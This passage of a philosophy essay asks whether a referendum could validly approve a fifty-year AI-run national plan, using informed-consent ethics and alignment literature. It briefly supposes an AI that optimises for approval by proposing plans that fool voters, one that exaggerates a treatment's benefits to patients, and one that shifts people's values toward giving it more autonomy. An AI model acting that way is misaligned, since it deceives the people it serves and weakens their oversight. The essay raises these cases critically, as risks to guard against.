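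He recommends that people who want to help a friend go no further than the friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept that. He thinks powerful AI systems call for different precautions, but the everyday rule shows what voters could check for themselves. If the AI says Ruth would change her vote once she knew who hears the care-home appeals, it can show her the evidence and ask her again. But it may have no evidence she could understand for a claim that she would change her vote after a thousand years of thought.

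## What an approval would justify

No one can check what Ruth would think after a thousand years, so the organisers still need approval from real voters, many of whom will misunderstand part of the plan. If the real Ruth votes yes because she wrongly believes a minister can overrule the AI on care-home places, it isn't clear that she has approved the plan.

Medical researchers routinely rely on approvals like hers. *Informed Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2021) mentions a survey of American cancer patients in clinical trials, in which 29 percent wrongly agreed that the treatment under study had already proved to be the best for their cancer, and another 40 percent were unsure. Consent is valid if it releases someone from a duty, such as a surgeon's duty not to cut people. On what Millum and Bromwich call the standard view, researchers must disclose certain facts because consent is valid only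 if the person understands them. If that view is right, many of these patients never validly consented and researchers should have stopped the trials, though hardly anyone has asked them to.

Experts also hesitate to apply the standard view. In a 2019 study, a panel agreed on the facts that people must understand before they donate to a biobank, a store of samples for research. A third of potential donors still missed at least one of these facts after reviewing them and retaking the test. For several of the facts, more than 30 percent of the panel were then unwilling to exclude people who didn't know them.

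### Must people understand what they approve?

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp gave the best-known defence of a demanding standard in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). They think of consent as autonomous authorisation, so people must substantially understand what they are authorising. As Millum and Bromwich describe this view, people must understand the facts they would themselves consider relevant to the decision. Where they learned those facts doesn't matter, so a heart surgeon can consent to heart surgery without having it explained. If the voter Ruth cares who has the final say over her mother's place, her approval is invalid by this standard.

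Somebody has to decide how much understanding is "substantial". *Respect for Autonomy and Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* reports that Beauchamp and James Childress accept that any such threshold might look arbitrary, and that they would set it according to the purpose of the act in question.

Millum and Bromwich raise a more serious objection, based on two cases. In the first, a researcher knows of two risks of a new drug, tells a volunteer about both, and adds that there may be others. In the second, she says the same thing but is hiding a third risk she knows about. The volunteer understands the same things in both cases, but his consent seems valid only in the first. Faden and Beauchamp also require consent to be largely free of control, so they could explain the second case by saying that the researcher controlled his decision. They would still have to explain why his consent is valid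 in the first case, even though he doesn't know about a risk he would consider relevant.

Gopal Sreenivasan argued in *The Lancet* in 2003 that valid consent to research doesn't require people to understand everything researchers must tell them. He thinks such a requirement needs a very strong justification because it would stop a great deal of valuable research. In the summary of a later version, *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (2007), he says that the standard view confuses an ethical aspiration with a minimum standard and makes researchers solely responsible for whether participants understand.

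Sreenivasan's main example is an ethics-committee-approved trial whose expected benefits to participants outweigh the risks to them. Understanding the risks helps people protect their interests, but in this trial the committee has already protected those interests. Bromwich (2014) replies in *Understanding, interests and informed consent* that hardly any trials are like this. Most involve extra blood tests, scans or biopsies that carry some risk and benefit only the research. In the few trials without such extras, participants who think their treatment is meant to help them are right. If Sreenivasan extended his argument to all low-risk research, he would lose his reason for excusing ignorance, because the participants' interests would no longer be fully protected.

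The fifty-year plan has no equivalent of the ethics committee. If independent experts could establish that the plan was good for Ruth, her mistake about the minister would matter less, but no one has a record of judging such plans. The plan will also be bad for some voters, such as villagers who depend on the railway.

Sreenivasan has since offered another argument in *Waiver or Understanding*, a recorded University of Oxford seminar. If people have a right to skip part of a disclosure and still join a trial, valid consent can't require them to understand that part. He gives the example of a dying patient who has decided to join a trial that is her last chance, and who refuses to hear the details because she fears they will scare her off. This is persuasive when the risk is her own. But a voter who skips the chapter on care homes is also deciding for other people, who haven't agreed to her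 ignorance.

Millum and Bromwich separate what people must be told from what they must understand. Disclosure prevents the person asking for consent from controlling the decision by choosing what the other person hears. The person asking must therefore disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. She must also use words the other person can follow. The person consenting has to understand only that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. They don't have to understand the risks. Someone can consent to lend a friend a car for an hour without knowing what the friend wants it for.

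On this view, a voter who never learned of the 2 percent chance of a grid failure could still validly approve the plan. Ruth's mistake about the minister is more serious. Millum and Bromwich say people must understand how their consent changes what others may do to them. Whether the AI has the final say is part of what Ruth is permitting, so her approval may be invalid even by this undemanding standard.

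Millum and Bromwich consider the objection that their standard would allow researchers to enrol Billy, who has epilepsy, in an early trial of a brain implant. Billy stares out of the window during the explanation and barely skims the form, but he knows that surgeons will open his skull and put something inside. Millum and Bromwich agree that enrolling him seems wrong. They argue that this is because researchers also have a duty to help people decide well, which becomes stricter as the stakes rise, so researchers should sometimes test people's understanding even when the consent is valid. By the same reasoning, the organisers of the referendum should test voters' understanding of anything irreversible.

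In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), Dougherty describes a refugee trapped in a collapsing shelter. A medic who doesn't speak the refugee's language could pull them out at once, with a 50 percent risk of paralysis. Engineers could free the refugee safely later, but there is a 10 percent chance that the shelter will kill the refugee first. The medic mimes pulling, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. The medic has hidden nothing and the refugee knows what the medic will do, but Dougherty thinks the thumbs-up can't justify the risk of paralysis. He concludes that valid consent also requires people to know the main risks and alternatives, even when no one can explain them.

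Millum and Bromwich could answer that the consent is valid but that the medic's duty of care makes it wrong to rely on that consent. The practical difference is small, because on either account the medic has to work out what would be best for the refugee.

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Manson and O'Neill start from the purpose of consent, which is to waive a duty. A surgeon normally has a duty not to cut people, and a patient's consent waives it for one operation. *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008), a review of the book, explains that they reject the usual view that a doctor simply transfers information to a patient. They think communication takes two active people and the standard of consent should depend on which duty the patient is waiving, so open-heart surgery requires a higher standard than taking a pulse does.

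This account fits the fifty-year plan badly, which counts against the plan. To approve its sixty pages, voters would have to waive many different claims at once. The AI might read Ruth's medical records, decide where her mother lives and close her railway station, and a single yes vote can't show which of these she has agreed to.

The waiver account has trouble explaining why a doctor should try again when a patient misunderstands an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* considers the idea, which it links to Manson and O'Neill, that consent rules exist to prevent coercion and deceit. If a patient misunderstands a crucial risk after an honest and excellent explanation, most people think the doctor should explain it again, although nobody has deceived anyone. Dougherty reads Manson and O'Neill as also requiring successful communication, which would explain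 why she should. But then widespread misunderstanding would invalidate much existing consent, as it would on the standard view.

### What consent changes

Millum and Bromwich illustrate the effect of consent with an example in which Shannon asks Yusef whether she may kiss him. If he says yes, she no longer has a duty not to kiss him. Everyone else still has that duty, and she still may not cut his hair. His permission applies now or very soon, but not tomorrow.

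Yusef's consent to the kiss doesn't show that it's a good idea. A patient can validly consent to an operation that does her no good, and her consent removes only the objection that the surgeon had no right to cut her. According to *Advance research directives*, consent also means that a third person has neither a duty nor a right to stop what the consenting person permitted. But Yusef can waive only his own claims, so his consent doesn't allow Shannon to kiss his brother.

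If votes were consent in this sense, the referendum would permit very little. Suppose all 40 million voters take part and 62 percent approve. That is 24.8 million people, just under half of a population of 50 million. The AI would have no permission to do anything to the 15.2 million who voted no or the 10 million who had no vote, most of them children.

Governments do many things without everyone's consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that changes to traffic rules can affect accident rates on a huge scale, and nobody thinks that each citizen must agree to them. Any authority a referendum has over the losing side must therefore come from democratic procedure, which usually includes courts, protection for minorities and another election in a few years. If no one can reverse a plan after year thirty, elections after that point can't undo it, so winning one vote is a weaker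 justification for the plan than for an ordinary law.

### Non-readers, opponents and people not yet born

Many voters will approve the plan without opening the description. Dougherty compares people who skip an information sheet to people who tick a box saying they have read the terms and conditions. If the terms are a reasonable length, those people are responsible for their own ignorance, and their consent is still valid. Sixty pages that take 80 minutes to read could be a reasonable length for a decision this large.

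This excuse covers only minor facts. On Dougherty's view, people can't take responsibility for ignorance of the main risks and alternatives, so approval from someone who doesn't know the arrangement is permanent would be invalid. The excuse also doesn't apply to people who tried to read the description and couldn't, unless they knew roughly how large the risks were and accepted them anyway.

The organisers might instead presume that people who didn't vote would have said yes. Doctors reason this way about unconscious patients in an emergency, when they can't ask and most people would agree to treatment. But non-voters are conscious, and the only evidence about their views is that 62 percent of those who voted approved. If non-voters have similar opinions, the presumption would be wrong for 38 percent of them.

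People who reject the plan are in a stronger position than people who approve it, because a refusal can count even when it is badly informed. Sreenivasan suggested that if reliable reviewers judge a trial to be good for participants, an ignorant decision to join should count as much as one to stay out. Bromwich answers that someone who ignorantly refuses an operation may miss a benefit, but nobody has violated her rights. If she ignorantly agrees and the surgeon operates, he has cut her without valid permission. *Contentment is not consent*, an article about the confinement of disabled people, goes further and argues that an objection has force even from somebody who couldn't validly consent.

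If the plan would fit every adult with a health monitor, anyone who refuses should therefore be exempt, even if they misread part of the plan. The railway is different because it must either close or stay open for everyone. Giving every opponent a veto over shared decisions would stop almost any plan, including a plan to keep things as they are. The villagers' refusal is still a reason to offer them something in return, such as a bus to the hospital.

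People who aren't born yet can't approve or refuse the plan. If the country has 600,000 births a year, 18 million people will have been born under the plan by year thirty. None will have waived anything, and their parents can't do so for them by voting. Dougherty says that when valid consent is impossible, people must act in the other person's best interests, which probably include that person's own values. Applied to future people, this means the plan has to be good for them, regardless of the vote. Their values will also depend partly on the plan, so today's voters can't determine those values independently of it.

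The organisers can at least leave these people able to change the arrangement. A patient can usually withdraw consent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that bioethicists generally disapprove of letting patients sign a blank cheque for whatever the doctor thinks best. Approving a permanent fifty-year plan would be close to signing such a cheque, and it would also bind people who never agreed to the plan.

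### A target, a veto or one step at a time

A surgeon chooses an operation because she expects it to help, usually on evidence from earlier patients, not because patients are likely to accept it. The patient can then refuse it, so approval in medicine works as a veto on plans chosen for other reasons. An AI that searches for the plan most likely to win a vote is instead maximising approval.

This difference can matter more than how good the judges are. Suppose judges approve 95 percent of good plans and 30 percent of bad ones. If a share b of the plans put to them is bad, the share of bad plans among those they approve is:

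0.30b / (0.30b + 0.95(1 − b))

Suppose the judges approve 95 percent of good plans and 30 percent of bad ones. If 100 of 1,000 plans are bad, they approve 855 good plans and 30 bad ones, so about 3 percent of the approved plans are bad. If selection for approval has filled the list with marketing worlds, so that 900 of the 1,000 are bad, they approve 95 good plans and 270 bad ones, and about 74 percent of the approved plans are bad.

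| Bad plans among those offered | Bad plans among those approved |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 76% | 50% |
| 90% | 74% |

The judges are equally careful in every row, so the country can learn little from an approval unless it also knows how the plan reached the ballot. The last row is probably too optimistic, because searching for plans that win approval would also favour bad plans that fool more than 30 percent of judges. If bad plans passed as often as good ones, 90 percent of the approved plans would be bad, the same share as before the vote.

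A veto also loses much of its value if the AI can keep resubmitting rejected plans. If each review has an independent 30 percent chance of passing a bad plan, that plan has an 83 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). Even if only 10 percent of the plans on the list were bad, about 8 percent of those that eventually passed would be bad. The organisers should therefore limit resubmissions.

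They could also ask for permission one step at a time. Suppose voters decide every five years whether to continue, and a decision to stop is permanent. Suppose also that they make mistakes at the same rates as before and that these mistakes are independent.

| | One vote on fifty years | A vote every five years |
|---|---|---|
| Average time a bad plan runs | 15 years | 2 years |
| Average time a good plan runs | 47.5 years | 38 years |

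Voting in steps greatly reduces the harm from bad plans, but a good plan now has a 40 percent chance of losing at least one of the ten votes. The organisers could soften this by letting voters restart a plan they had stopped.

The real benefit could be smaller or larger than the table suggests. If voters make the same mistake at every vote, a bad plan that passes once will keep passing. But later voters can see what the last five years were like, which should help them notice a failure.

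Steps help only if people can undo them. The country can reopen a railway fairly easily if it has kept the track, but taking care-home decisions back from the AI would be much harder once everybody who knew how to make them has retired. Before each vote, the organisers should ask what it would take to go back in five years. If nobody could, they should keep some staff in practice.

### What else an AI could aim at

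If approval is only a veto, something else has to guide the AI while it makes the plan. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a system negotiate and agree on its standards. Different systems would have different standards, so no single AI would have to satisfy the combined preferences of humanity.

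An AI that allocates care-home places might have to treat similar cases alike, give reasons, and leave appeals to somebody else. A voter can understand the last rule in a few seconds without imagining what society would look like in thirty years. This is an advantage over the approval test, because people are much more likely to understand a rule about the AI's job than a description of a whole society.

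Role-based standards still need a kind of approval, since the people affected have to agree on them, and future people can't take part in that agreement. Rules for separate systems also don't determine what the country as a whole will be like.

In *Position* (June 2026), Kazeev and Phan object that negotiation may endorse bad values if the negotiators hold them. They propose a fixed floor that no preference can override. The AI should be as competent as possible at solving people's problems, but only by accurate, honest and lawful means. Measures other than approval would show whether it succeeds. For example, evaluators could score its forecasts against what happens and check whether its stated confidence matches its internal probabilities.

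There is a good reason to treat honesty as a limit rather than one goal among several. If evaluators scored an AI only on patients' health, it could learn to exaggerate how well a treatment works, because confident patients are more likely to keep taking it. An AI that weighed honesty against health might decide that the lie was worth it. Treating honesty as a limit forbids the lie, however much good it would do.

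An honesty floor would make the referendum much safer. But Kazeev and Phan allow an honest AI to choose its framing and emphasis, as a tactful doctor does, and those choices can change people's decisions even when every fact is true. The floor also doesn't settle whether to close the railway. When people disagree about which outcome matters, Kazeev and Phan treat the choice as a legitimate trade-off between values. Someone still has to make that choice, and a vote is one reasonable way to do so.

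In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026), Großmann doubts that human values provide any fixed target. He argues that values differ between people and change over time, and that AI systems can themselves cause the change, which he calls "performative target shift". For example, people who deal with AI every day may gradually become more willing to let it act on its own.

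Großmann also warns against judging alignment only by how things turn out. Suppose an AI in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. People then could reasonably have called this aligned with what they wanted. If transformers later did great harm, a judge who looked only at the results would have to call the same act misaligned. He therefore wants people to set the target in advance, much as negligence law judges an action by what people could have known at the time.

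A referendum does fix something in advance, such as the fact that 62 percent of voters approved a certain description on a certain day. People can later test whether the AI delivered the future that voters approved. But the verdict becomes less relevant as the population and its values change. Großmann considers the proposal that a fair process should choose the AI's principles, and answers that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

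Voting every five years would keep the verdict up to date, but it would also let the AI benefit from any change in values it had caused. At each vote, the organisers could ask voters which changes in their own opinions they would welcome and which would alarm them. If voters in year five say it would alarm them to stop caring who hears the appeals, and by year ten most people no longer care, the organisers should find out why before they count another yes vote.
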